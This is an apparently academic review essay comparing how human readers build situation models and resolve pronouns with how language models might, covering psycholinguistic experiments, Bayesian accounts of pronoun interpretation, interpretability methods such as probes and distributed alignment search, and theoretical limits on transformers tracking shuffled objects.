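Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso defended the situation model in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994). They argue that readers search for meaning by trying to build a representation that serves their own goals, is coherent both locally and across the whole text, and explains why things happen and why the text mentions them. They expect readers to make only some inferences. According to Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), these are inferences about what caused an event and about a character's larger goals, because they explain the characters' actions.

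The dishes story shows where the two sides differ. A reader who wonders why "she" dropped the knife will probably decide that Mary was startled at having hurt John, which requires "she" to be Mary. Constructionists should therefore expect readers to work out whom "she" refers to, but Greene and colleagues found no sign that they did. Constructionists can answer that readers may stop looking for explanations when they read a long series of unconnected vignettes at a pace set by a computer.

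The evidence on goals has a similar limit. Debra Long and colleagues found that readers inferred characters' larger goals, but *Superordinate Goal Inferences* notes that these readers had plenty of time. A minimalist could say that they were making a deliberate effort.

For pronouns, the two sides may be closer than they sound. *Minimalism versus constructionism* argues that local coherence often depends on the processes that constructionists describe. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", for example, the two clauses are adjacent, but connecting them takes knowledge about telephone calls. Under McKoon and Ratcliff's own hypothesis, readers can therefore make this inference automatically if they need it for the sentence to make sense.

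### Good enough for the task

Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed in 2002 that readers build a representation that is "good enough" for their task and may leave parts of it vague. A well-known example is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses put on the Ark. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) suggests that people can be so busy with the number that they don't notice the name should be Noah. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar result for noun phrases. Levine, Guzman and Klin used a text that mentioned a tart in passing, then a cake, and later "the dessert", and found no evidence that readers connected the dessert with the tart.

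Stewart and colleagues tested whether how deeply people read depends on the questions they expect. Their main sentence was "Paul lent Rick the CD before he left for the holidays." Either man could have left, and other people had rated both readings about equally plausible. In the control sentences one character was a woman, so the pronoun's gender identified the referent. One group of readers always got a question that depended on the pronoun, while the other got simple yes-or-no questions after only a third of the sentences.

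| Time to read the sentence | Questions about the pronoun | Occasional simple questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun could be either person | 4,714 ms | 4,183 ms |
| Pronoun refers to the first person | 4,047 ms | 4,254 ms |
| Pronoun refers to the second person | 4,136 ms | 4,273 ms |

Ambiguity cost readers more than half a second when they expected to be asked about it, and nothing otherwise.

A second experiment tested how readers handled the ambiguous pronoun when they would not be asked about it. It used only simple questions and added a sentence in which "he" goes to the Bahamas and sends a postcard to Rick (so "he" is Paul) or to Paul (so "he" is Rick). At the name, readers took 1,062 milliseconds after an ambiguous first sentence and 897 after an unambiguous one. It made no difference which man the name ruled out. If readers had assumed that "he" was Paul because his name came first,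 a postcard to Paul should have slowed them more than one to Rick. Stewart and colleagues conclude that readers left the pronoun unresolved until they had the information to resolve it.

Readers might instead have guessed, sometimes picking Paul and sometimes Rick. Half the guesses would be wrong, which would also slow reading at the name. This is a version of the unrestricted race model, in which the reader adopts whichever interpretation comes to mind first. The model also implies that an ambiguous pronoun should be faster to read than an unambiguous one, because no guess can clash with its gender. Stewart and colleagues found no such advantage and rejected the model, but they had only 44 readers. Grant, Sloggett and Dillon did find the advantage in two eye-movement studies in 2020.

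A larger Dutch study, *The processing of ambiguous pronominal reference is sensitive to depth of processing*, tried to resolve this with 60 sentences and 147 readers. Ambiguous pronouns again slowed readers only when the questions depended on them, and ambiguity gave no reliable advantage with the other questions. Asked who had left, Dutch readers chose the first-mentioned man 71% of the time, compared with 54% in the English study. The effect of expected questions seems reliable, but it is still unclear whether readers who expect no question leave the pronoun unresolved or make a quick guess.

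This complicates a common way of comparing people with language models, which is to predict reading times from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the next word. Zarcone and colleagues point out that surprisal reflects how predictable a word is and leaves out the reader's attention and goals. A model gives each word of the sentence about Paul and Rick the same surprisal whatever question follows, unless the earlier text hints at it. The two groups of human readers differed by half a second on that sentence.

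### Retrieval by cues

On one account, readers who do settle a pronoun use it like a search query. McKoon describes an early version in which the reader compares the pronoun's features with every entity in memory at once. Each entity matches to some degree, depending on its own features and on how prominent it is. If one entity matches well, and clearly better than the rest, it becomes the referent. If none does, or if two match about equally well, the reader leaves the pronoun open or starts to think about it deliberately.

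Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth later built a computer model of reading based on this kind of retrieval. *Retrieval Interference in Syntactic Processing* (Patil, Vasishth and Lewis, 2016) applies the model to reflexives such as "himself", using a text about a worried man called Jonathan: "He remembered that the surgeon had pricked himself with a used syringe needle." Grammatically, "himself" can refer only to the surgeon.

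When the model reaches "himself", it searches memory for an item with four properties: masculine, a noun, a subject, and in the current clause. Each property is a cue that passes activation to every item that has it. The surgeon has all four if the reader assumes that surgeons are men, and Jonathan has all but the last. The model retrieves the item with the most activation, and higher activation makes retrieval faster. But each cue divides a limited amount of activation among the items that match it, so when another character is also masculine, as Jonathan is, the surgeon gets less from the gender cue and retrieval slows down. Activation also varies randomly, so the model occasionally retrieves Jonathan instead.

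Changing the character's name and the reflexive gives four versions of the sentence:

| Person worrying | Reflexive | Cues the surgeon matches | Cues the other person matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan | himself | 4 | 3 |
| Jennifer | himself | 4 | 2 |
| Jennifer | herself | 3 | 3 |
| Jonathan | herself | 3 | 2 |

The model should make the most mistakes with Jennifer and "herself", where the two people match equally many cues. Patrick Sturt had asked readers of such texts who pricked whom. A rival whose gender matched the reflexive did mislead them most when the surgeon's assumed gender didn't match it. But Sturt's eye-movement data showed no early sign of this confusion, and he attributed it to a later stage of reading. Patil and colleagues changed the design to make the test more sensitive and found early effects.

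For ordinary pronouns, the evidence for such interference is weaker. In "John thought that Bill liked him", the grammar rules out Bill as the referent of "him". Chow, Lewis and Phillips (2014), in *Immediate sensitivity to structural constraints in pronoun resolution*, asked whether readers still consider Bill at first because he is a man. If they do, "Jane thought that Bill liked him" should cause no immediate trouble, since Bill's gender fits. But readers slowed down when the only person the grammar allowed had the wrong gender, and Bill's presence didn't reduce the slowdown. Chow and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Badecker and Straub in which an extra man had slowed reading, and did not find the effect. They conclude that grammar and gender limit the candidates together from the start.

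None of these cues can identify the pronoun's referent in the sentence about Paul and George. A preference for subjects picks Paul in both versions, which is wrong for "available". To retrieve George, the reader would have to use "available" as a cue, and memory would have to represent George as someone who may or may not be free to talk, which is information that isn't in the sentence.

### Weighing the candidates

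Andrew Kehler and Hannah Rohde treat a pronoun as evidence about what the speaker had in mind. Before hearing it, a listener already has some expectation about whom the speaker will mention next. The listener then considers how likely the speaker would be to use a pronoun for each person, and combines the two by Bayes' rule, as *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* sets out:

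$$P(\text{referent} \mid \text{pronoun}) = \frac{P(\text{pronoun} \mid \text{referent})\; P(\text{referent})}{\sum_{r} P(\text{pronoun} \mid r)\; P(r)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible referents and makes the probabilities add up to one. Take "John blamed Bill because he", with invented numbers. Suppose that after "because", speakers mention Bill next 80% of the time and John 20%. Suppose also that they use "he" 90% of the time when they mention John, the subject, but only 50% of the time when they mention Bill, because they often repeat Bill's name.

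| | John | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being mentioned next | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of "he" if mentioned | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Hearing "he" raises John's chances from 20% to 31%, but Bill is still more likely. So a speaker can prefer pronouns for one person even though a listener who hears a pronoun tends to think it means the other.

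To test the account, researchers can have one group of people continue "John blamed Bill because" and another continue "John blamed Bill because he". The first group's continuations show whom people mention next and when they use a pronoun for him, and the second group's show how people interpret "he". *A Bayesian Approach to German Personal and Demonstrative Pronouns* defines the weak form of the account as the claim that these separate measurements roughly satisfy the equation. This form has explained cases in which speakers strongly favour pronouns for the subject but listeners lean towards the object.

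The strong form adds that the two terms depend on different things: the meaning of the sentence affects who is mentioned next, while the choice of a pronoun depends on factors such as who was the subject. *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?* (2021) casts doubt on this. The study used a computer model to estimate how predictable each referent was at the point where a text mentioned it. Predictability helped to explain whether the writer had used a pronoun, a name or a longer phrase, even after the analysis controlled for distance, frequency and grammatical role. The finding is a correlation in written texts, but if the strong form were right, predictability should explain little after those controls.

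If the sentence continues "because he needed a scapegoat", the listener can apply the same rule again. Suppose a person who blames someone is twenty times as likely to need a scapegoat as the person blamed. Multiplying John's 0.18 by twenty gives 3.6, against 0.4 for Bill, so "he" is now 90% likely to be John. The factor of twenty comes from knowledge of why people blame each other, which the listener needs in order to apply Bayes' rule but cannot get from the rule itself.

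### Which predictions separate the accounts

If listeners expect a particular person to be mentioned next, that expectation should affect them before they hear the pronoun. The Finnish listeners behaved as though they had such an expectation, looking early at the person favoured by the verb. Retrieval theorists have another explanation. McKoon, Greene and Ratcliff (1993), in *Discourse models, pronoun resolution, and the implicit causality of verbs*, proposed that verbs such as "admire" and "amaze" make one of the two people more accessible in memory. The pronoun would then start a search that already favours that person.

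Cases where speakers and listeners prefer different people are more informative. If a single scale of prominence governed both speaking and interpretation, listeners would choose the person speakers most readily call "he". Kehler and Rohde's account allows the two preferences to differ, but their equation doesn't include time, so it doesn't explain why readers would slow down when another possible referent resembles the right one. Accounts based on memory retrieval predict this delay, and the evidence for it is better for "himself" than for "him".

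The accounts can also be combined. A reader might use retrieval to find the candidates and probabilities to weigh them, then put in more effort when a question depends on who the pronoun refers to. In the sentence about Paul and Rick, the probabilities are close to even, and a reader loses nothing by stopping after weighing them.

The rival accounts still need some representation of the people and things that the text is about. McKoon accepts this, and in her account pronouns refer to entities in a "discourse model". These entities are conceptual, so the text need not have named them. In her example, somebody is asked for a CD of *Abbey Road* and replies that she has CDs of all "their" stuff. Nobody has mentioned the Beatles, but the album title brings them to mind. McKoon explains Gernsbacher's plates in the same way. Her discourse model is much of what other psychologists mean by a situation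 model, although it may contain far less detail.

A fair comparison between people and language models therefore depends on the sentence and the task. If a model doesn't clearly favor Paul or Rick as the one who left for the holidays, it may do no worse than a person who doesn't expect to be asked about it. But people have no trouble working out whether it was Paul or George who wasn't available, so a model that can't do this does worse than they do.

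## What interpretability evidence would count for or against a match

A model that picks George as the one who wasn't available might have represented the phone call, or it might only have learned that "available" tends to describe the person named after "call". Both would produce the same answer, so correct answers can't show whether a language model builds situation models. A better test divides the psychologists' account into claims that could each be false independently of the others.

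| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Cheapest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents people, things and relations, including unstated ones | After the sentence about Paul, the activations contain the fact that the two men haven't talked | The activations contain only the words that occurred | Word association: "call" and "available" often occur together |
| It builds this before it needs it | The fact is present before any pronoun or question depends on it | The fact appears only once something calls for it | Query-time retrieval from the wording |
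| It revises this when events occur | After "George rang back", the activations contain the fact that they have talked | The old fact still determines the answer | Recency: the latest mention wins |
| It uses this to interpret the pronoun | Changing the representation changes the referent as the new situation requires | The referent stays the same, or the change just brings in a name from another text | Copying a name or pronoun from earlier in the text |
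| It generalises beyond particular words | The same components do the same job with new names, verbs and paraphrases | A synonym or an unfamiliar verb breaks it | Memorised phrases |

Word association is hard to rule out. Yamakoshi and colleagues point out that anyone would guess that a pie, rather than a boat, "was tasty" without reading the rest of the sentence. The names Paul and George go equally well with "available", but many Winograd pairs use ordinary nouns, which are less evenly matched.

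Some texts can distinguish between several rival explanations at once. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a text that refers to a technician as "they" and a customer as "she" before mentioning the technician again. A model that repeats the latest pronoun will produce "she", and one that relies on stereotypes about technicians will produce "he". Only a model that has kept the link between the technician and "they" will correctly produce "they". Keeping this link, called binding, is itself a fairly simple process, since the model can copy the pronoun without representing anything about repairs.

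People don't always fit all five claims either, as the ambiguous sentence about Paul and Rick showed, so researchers should compare a model with human readers of the same text.

### Three senses of "dynamic"

Psychologists call situation models dynamic because readers build and change them as they read. In a transformer, "dynamic" could mean that the representation changes from word to word, that it changes from layer to layer at one word, or that the model builds it when queried.

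Suppose a ring is in a red box and a watch is in a blue box, and both boxes are in the kitchen. Ana carries the red box to the attic, Ben carries it from there to the cellar, and the text then asks where the ring is. The three possibilities predict different activations:

| Sense of "dynamic" | Before the question | At the last word of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Word to word | The ring is in the attic after Ana's sentence and in the cellar after Ben's, while the watch stays in the kitchen | The model looks up the cellar |
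| Layer to layer | Each sentence's own content, with no running record of the ring | Kitchen in early layers, then attic, then cellar |
| Assembly at the query | The same as for layer to layer | The model combines the relevant facts in parallel, without passing through the earlier places in order |

Only change from word to word counts as incremental tracking, which is what most psychologists mean by updating. Assembling the answer at the query also takes several layers, because the model has to find the right box before it can find the right place. But unlike in layer-to-layer tracking, the ring's earlier locations don't appear in sequence across those layers.

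Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities with probes on texts about boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. The results favoured the possibility that models assemble the relevant information when they reach the query.

Masked models such as ALBERT process the whole sentence at once, so they can't update a representation word by word. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe situation models as dynamic because a reader can't know in advance which facts will matter, but ALBERT could only build one across its layers. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a model keeps track of a story as it unfolds.

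### What probes can show

A probe that succeeds at a point before the question supports the claim that the model builds the representation in advance. But even showing that the information is there requires a baseline. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A probe is itself trained, so it may learn to work out the answer from whatever trace of the words the vectors retain.

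Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test interpretability findings against explicit alternatives. For a probe, the obvious alternatives are a network with random weights and a classifier given only the words.

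The sentence about Paul needs the second comparison. In that pair, "he" is always George when the adjective is "available" and Paul when it is "successful", so a probe at the last word could score 100% just by recognising the adjective. A fairer test would train the probe on sentences about phone calls and test it on sentences about invitations or loans, where other words determine whom the pronoun refers to.

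A model can also contain information that it never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron to the copy. The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, but a probe could still read the subject's gender from that neuron perfectly.

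A probe may fail even when the vector it reads contains the information. Most probes are linear. They take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and check whether it passes a threshold. Suppose a model marks "he" as the caller when two of those numbers have the same sign, and as the person called when their signs differ. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two numbers can separate these cases.

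*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a similar case involving a GPT model trained on the board game Othello. The first study concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work well if they are trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation with a causal role in a pretrained large language model, so the problem may be less common than it could be in principle.

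A probe at one position can also miss information spread over several positions, even though a causal model's attention heads can combine that information later. Tang and colleagues mainly probed the last word of an unfinished question. They also probed the question's other words and the full stop before the question, and got the best results at the last word. This makes a hidden running record less likely, but the probes read one position at a time, so they could have missed a record spread over several.

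### What interchange interventions can show

An interchange intervention that swaps the vector for "available" in an early layer is uninformative because it is almost the same as changing the word, which should change the answer in any model that gets both sentences right. A swap at a word that both sentences share, such as "tried", is more informative.

The choice of the second sentence matters too. Suppose researchers take the activation from a sentence in which Anna tried to call Lucy but wasn't successful, and insert it into the sentence in which Paul tried to call George but George wasn't available. If the activation encodes that the pronoun refers to the caller, the model should switch from George to Paul. If the model switches to Anna, the activation carried a name, and copying explains the result.

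Yamakoshi and colleagues swap one component at a time, which they point out can mislead in two ways. If two attention heads each supply part of the evidence for George and the model needs both parts, swapping either head changes the answer. Each head then seems to make its own contribution, and the researcher counts one joint effect twice. If either head would be enough alone, swapping one changes nothing because the other still supplies enough evidence, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters.

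Testing every combination of heads would solve both problems, but it isn't practical. The largest ALBERT model has 64 heads, which gives about 18 billion billion combinations before accounting for different layers and words.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping a whole vector replaces everything in it, although only part of it may concern the pronoun. That part is seldom a separate set of neurons, because a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search to find the relevant part.

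The researcher starts with an algorithm that the model might be following. In the Paul and George example, the algorithm could first determine whether the pronoun refers to the caller or the person called, store that role as a variable, and then output the name of the person in that role. The researcher then looks for a part of the model's activations that behaves like this variable.

Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It computes two internal values and an output, and a positive output means "true":

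$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network's output is correct for every pair of inputs. It is 0.08 when both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise. We can test whether *h*₁ represents the first input by running the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but replacing *h*₁ with its value from a run in which both inputs are 1. If *h*₁ represented the first input, the output should now be positive, meaning "true". But *h*₁ becomes 0.60 while *h*₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, meaning "false".

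However, the network does keep the two inputs separate. Its weights rotate them by 20 degrees, so undoing this rotation on the internal values recovers the inputs. If the researcher makes the swap on the recovered inputs and then reapplies the rotation, the output is 0.08, as the algorithm predicts. The first test failed only because it swapped along the wrong axes.

Distributed alignment search does the same with much longer vectors. If *R* is the rotation, the new activation is

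$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_{\text{keep}}\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{swap}}\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

*h*<sub>base</sub> comes from the sentence under test and *h*<sub>source</sub> from the other sentence. *P*<sub>swap</sub> selects the rotated dimensions to replace, and *P*<sub>keep</sub> selects the rest. The search adjusts *R* gradually until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. In the original version, the researcher chooses how many dimensions to swap. Trinley and colleagues use a later version that learns this number too.

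The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the algorithm predicts a change from George to Paul in 100 new sentences and the model's answer changes that way in 90, the accuracy is 90%.

A perfect alignment score doesn't show what the variable represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. They found an alignment with 100% accuracy for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But they could split this variable into two parts, each of which just identified one of the words.

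They also trained a small network to compare two pairs of items and say whether both pairs match or both don't. They again reached 100%, but they couldn't break the variable for "these two are the same" down into the separate items, so this network had computed a relation. A variable that seems to represent "George couldn't be reached" would need to pass the same check, since it might just be "George" and "available" side by side.

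### When an alignment fits too easily

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which assumes that the model encodes information along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some alignment will match the two. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it.

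Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried this on language models. In their task, two friends find a mango, one of them gives it to someone, and the model has to name the other friend. With a flexible non-linear alignment, untrained models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The algorithm could also be aligned with two small, fully trained models that couldn't do the task. In the larger model they followed through training, linear alignments came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

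A linear alignment may miss a variable that the model has, while a flexible one may introduce a variable that the model lacks. Tests on new sentences help because the proof shows only that a perfect alignment exists, not that a researcher can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on new inputs.

Linear alignments can mislead too, as *Parasite Features* shows with the extra neuron for gender. Suppose the model also has a direction for verb number, where a positive value produces "are" and a negative one "is". Suppose too that a sentence about a man has a gender value of −1 and a number value of −0.5, while one about a woman has +1 and −0.5. The model correctly continues both with "is". A researcher then replaces the man sentence's component along the diagonal between the two directions with the woman sentence's. This moves the sentence about the man to a gender value of 0 and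 a number value of +0.5, so the model continues it with "are".

The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", which it never does. The swap only used the difference in gender to shift the model's activation along the number direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignments slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for identifying a real feature.

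The same thing could happen with pronouns if one direction separated successful calls from failed ones and another pushed the answer towards the first name. One safeguard is to train an alignment on one set of texts, freeze it, and test it on texts where the rival explanations make different predictions. When Trinley and colleagues did this, the alignments for binding and for stereotypes tended to succeed and fail on the same texts, so the two were hard to tell apart, although they had looked like separate mechanisms when each was tested alone.

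### The same task and the same mechanism

If a model passed all these tests on Winograd pairs, Yamakoshi and colleagues would call this functional equivalence on a specific task. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the model builds the same kind of situation model as people do. They argue that any system has to be "lazy" and represent only what matters for the task, because nobody can list every property of a situation. In the Paul and George example, it may be enough to represent who was free and who succeeded.

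A fuller situation model should be useful for more than interpreting the pronoun. If Paul couldn't reach George, he may try again later, and George may find a missed call. A researcher could make a swap that changes "he" from George to Paul and check whether the model also continues the story differently. If both change in the way the new situation requires, they probably depend on a shared representation, whereas a shortcut for pronouns should leave the rest of the story unchanged.

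To show that a language model shares the human mechanism, researchers would also need to find that it has trouble where people do, for example with a character whose scene has ended. This still wouldn't prove it, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Psychologists still disagree about whether readers revise a situation model or replace it, so there is no settled human mechanism to compare a language model with.

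There is also no complete account of the mechanism in a large language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a strict standard that requires an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. For example, researchers have found attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier. To meet this standard, they would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the result into a prediction.

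Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly out of concern that fewer problems will show up in models' output as they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Other researchers are optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

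A study of pronouns has to trace enough of the path from the words to the chosen referent to rule out association, recency and copying as explanations. It can do this without explaining the whole model. Even a good description of every neuron wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't explain how the neurons together produce the choice of George.

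## Shuffled objects: whether a fixed number of layers can track a changing situation

Each update to a situation model starts from the result of the previous one. If Ana puts down the red box and Ben carries it one room further, a reader has to know where Ana left it to work out where it is now. A long story can require dozens of such updates, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so theorists have asked whether it could do the updating even with ideal training. In their usual test case, objects lie in numbered boxes, a series of swaps follows, and the transformer has to work out where each object ends up. Knowledge of the world doesn't help, and leaving out any one swap gives the wrong arrangement.

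| Event | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ring | key | coin |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | key | ring | coin |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | key | coin | ring |
| Swap boxes 1 and 3 | ring | coin | key |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | coin | ring | key |

A causal transformer could work through this table row by row and store each arrangement at the position of the swap that produced it. Each arrangement would then appear at least one layer later than the previous one, because an attention head can only read what earlier layers have computed at other positions. A model with 12 layers would therefore lose track after about 12 swaps. A recurrent neural network, an older design, doesn't have this problem because it carries a vector from word to word and updates it at each one.

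### Why depth limits tracking

A transformer might use a cleverer method than going row by row. To find out what any method could achieve, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. A gate can take any number of inputs and check, for example, whether most of them are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
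- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate takes at most two inputs, and the number of gates again grows only polynomially.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) summarise earlier proofs, including their own, that a transformer that answers straight after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because its number of layers, and so its depth, stays fixed however long the input is.

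*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) applies this to shuffled objects. David Barrington had proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a shuffle of five objects. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow five objects through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, but most theorists believe they are different.

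Three objects are easier to track. After an even number of swaps, only three of the six possible arrangements can occur, and after an odd number, only the other three. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) shows that identifying which of the three has occurred also takes only a kind of counting, which a circuit of fixed depth can do.

When *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) appeared in June, nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The paper calls strong lower bounds against TC⁰ a central open problem. That problem may be solved soon. Aaronson's November blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes AI proofs of two results that complexity theorists had wanted for decades: an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices.

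The limit is also about an idealised model. The number of layers stays fixed while the text grows without bound, and the numbers inside the model can have only slightly more digits as the text gets longer. The model must also give the right answer for every possible sequence. A real model could therefore get every story of a realistic length right without contradicting the theorem.

### Combining swaps in pairs

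A model can save layers because the order of the swaps matters but the grouping doesn't. It can work out the joint effect of the third and fourth swaps before it knows what the first two did. For the four swaps above, the first round of work combines the swaps in pairs, and the second round combines the two results:

| Whatever is in | Swaps 1 and 2 move it to | Swaps 3 and 4 move it to | All four move it to |
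|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | box 3 | box 3 | box 2 |
| Box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | box 3 |
| Box 3 | box 2 | box 2 | box 1 |

To fill in the last column for box 1, follow its contents to box 3 with the first pair, then look up where the second pair sends the contents of box 3, which is box 2. The ring started in box 1, so it ends in box 2, as in the first table. (The two pairs happen to have the same effect, although they consist of different swaps.)

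Four swaps took two rounds instead of four. Eight swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten, because each round doubles the number of swaps that a single result covers. In a transformer, every position can do this at once. After the first round, each position holds the combined effect of the latest two swaps, and after the second, the latest four. By the end, each position holds the combined effect of all the swaps up to that position, which amounts to a running record of the situation. Until then, the vectors represent rearrangements, such as "whatever is in box 1 goes to box 3", rather than the location of any particular object.

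Bingbin Liu and colleagues described a transformer that works like this in 2023, but with an unusual architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that more standard transformers can do it too. Their construction covers any process with a finite number of possible states, and for an input of *n* steps it needs

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5 \text{ layers.}$$

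That comes to 29 layers for 64 steps, few enough to fit in a small language model with 32 layers. A model with 80 layers would have enough for more than 250,000 steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adapts the method to models whose numbers have few digits by making the vectors slightly longer instead.

These results are about what some setting of the weights could do. To see what training produces, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and measured how many steps into a sequence each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that number of steps took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. On their fitted line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 steps and 24 layers for about 310. Making the vectors longer helped much less,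 since doubling their length added only about seven steps.

Trained models can also perform worse than theory allows. In the 2024 experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, even with a set of rearrangements that fixed-depth circuits can handle. A single-layer recurrent network learned all the tasks at every length.

### What trained models do with shuffled objects

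Li and colleagues looked inside trained transformers to see which method they use. They took models from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, some already trained on text and some not, and trained them on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current arrangement. Li and colleagues considered four methods and worked out what each would look like from outside:

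| Method | Layers needed | What a probe should find in deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | One per step | The arrangement becomes readable for one more position per layer |
| All steps at once | A fixed number (three objects only) | It becomes readable everywhere within a few layers |
| Pairwise | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | It becomes readable for about twice as many positions per layer |
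| Odd or even first, then pairwise | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | The same, but whether the number of swaps is odd or even is readable early on |

The models fell into two groups, which matched the two pairwise methods. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the model gave a different final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and checked whether the original answer came back. The length of the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with the layer's depth, as it should if information about the first step moves twice as far along the sequence with each layer.

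Attention patterns and accuracy on long sequences also distinguished the two pairwise methods. In models that first determine whether the number of swaps is odd or even, some early attention heads attended mainly to rearrangements that amount to an odd number of swaps. These models could still tell odd from even on sequences too long for them to give the full arrangement. In the purely pairwise models, accuracy on both tasks collapsed at the same length, and attention in the later layers formed a sparse, tree-like pattern.

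Chance played a large part in which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which one a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on text mostly learned the purely pairwise method, which worked better on longer sequences. But even these models were reliable only up to about the length they had trained on.

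Li and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step method. Most of their experiments used a Pythia model with 12 layers, which couldn't have tracked 100 steps that way. More surprisingly, they didn't find the all-at-once method either, even with three objects, where it would have worked. They also note that another method might produce the same evidence as the pairwise ones, so their results fit pairwise combination without proving it.

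### Learning to track from text

During training, the models in these experiments were given the correct arrangement after every step, which ordinary text doesn't provide. A storyteller may mention only once that the ring is in the attic.

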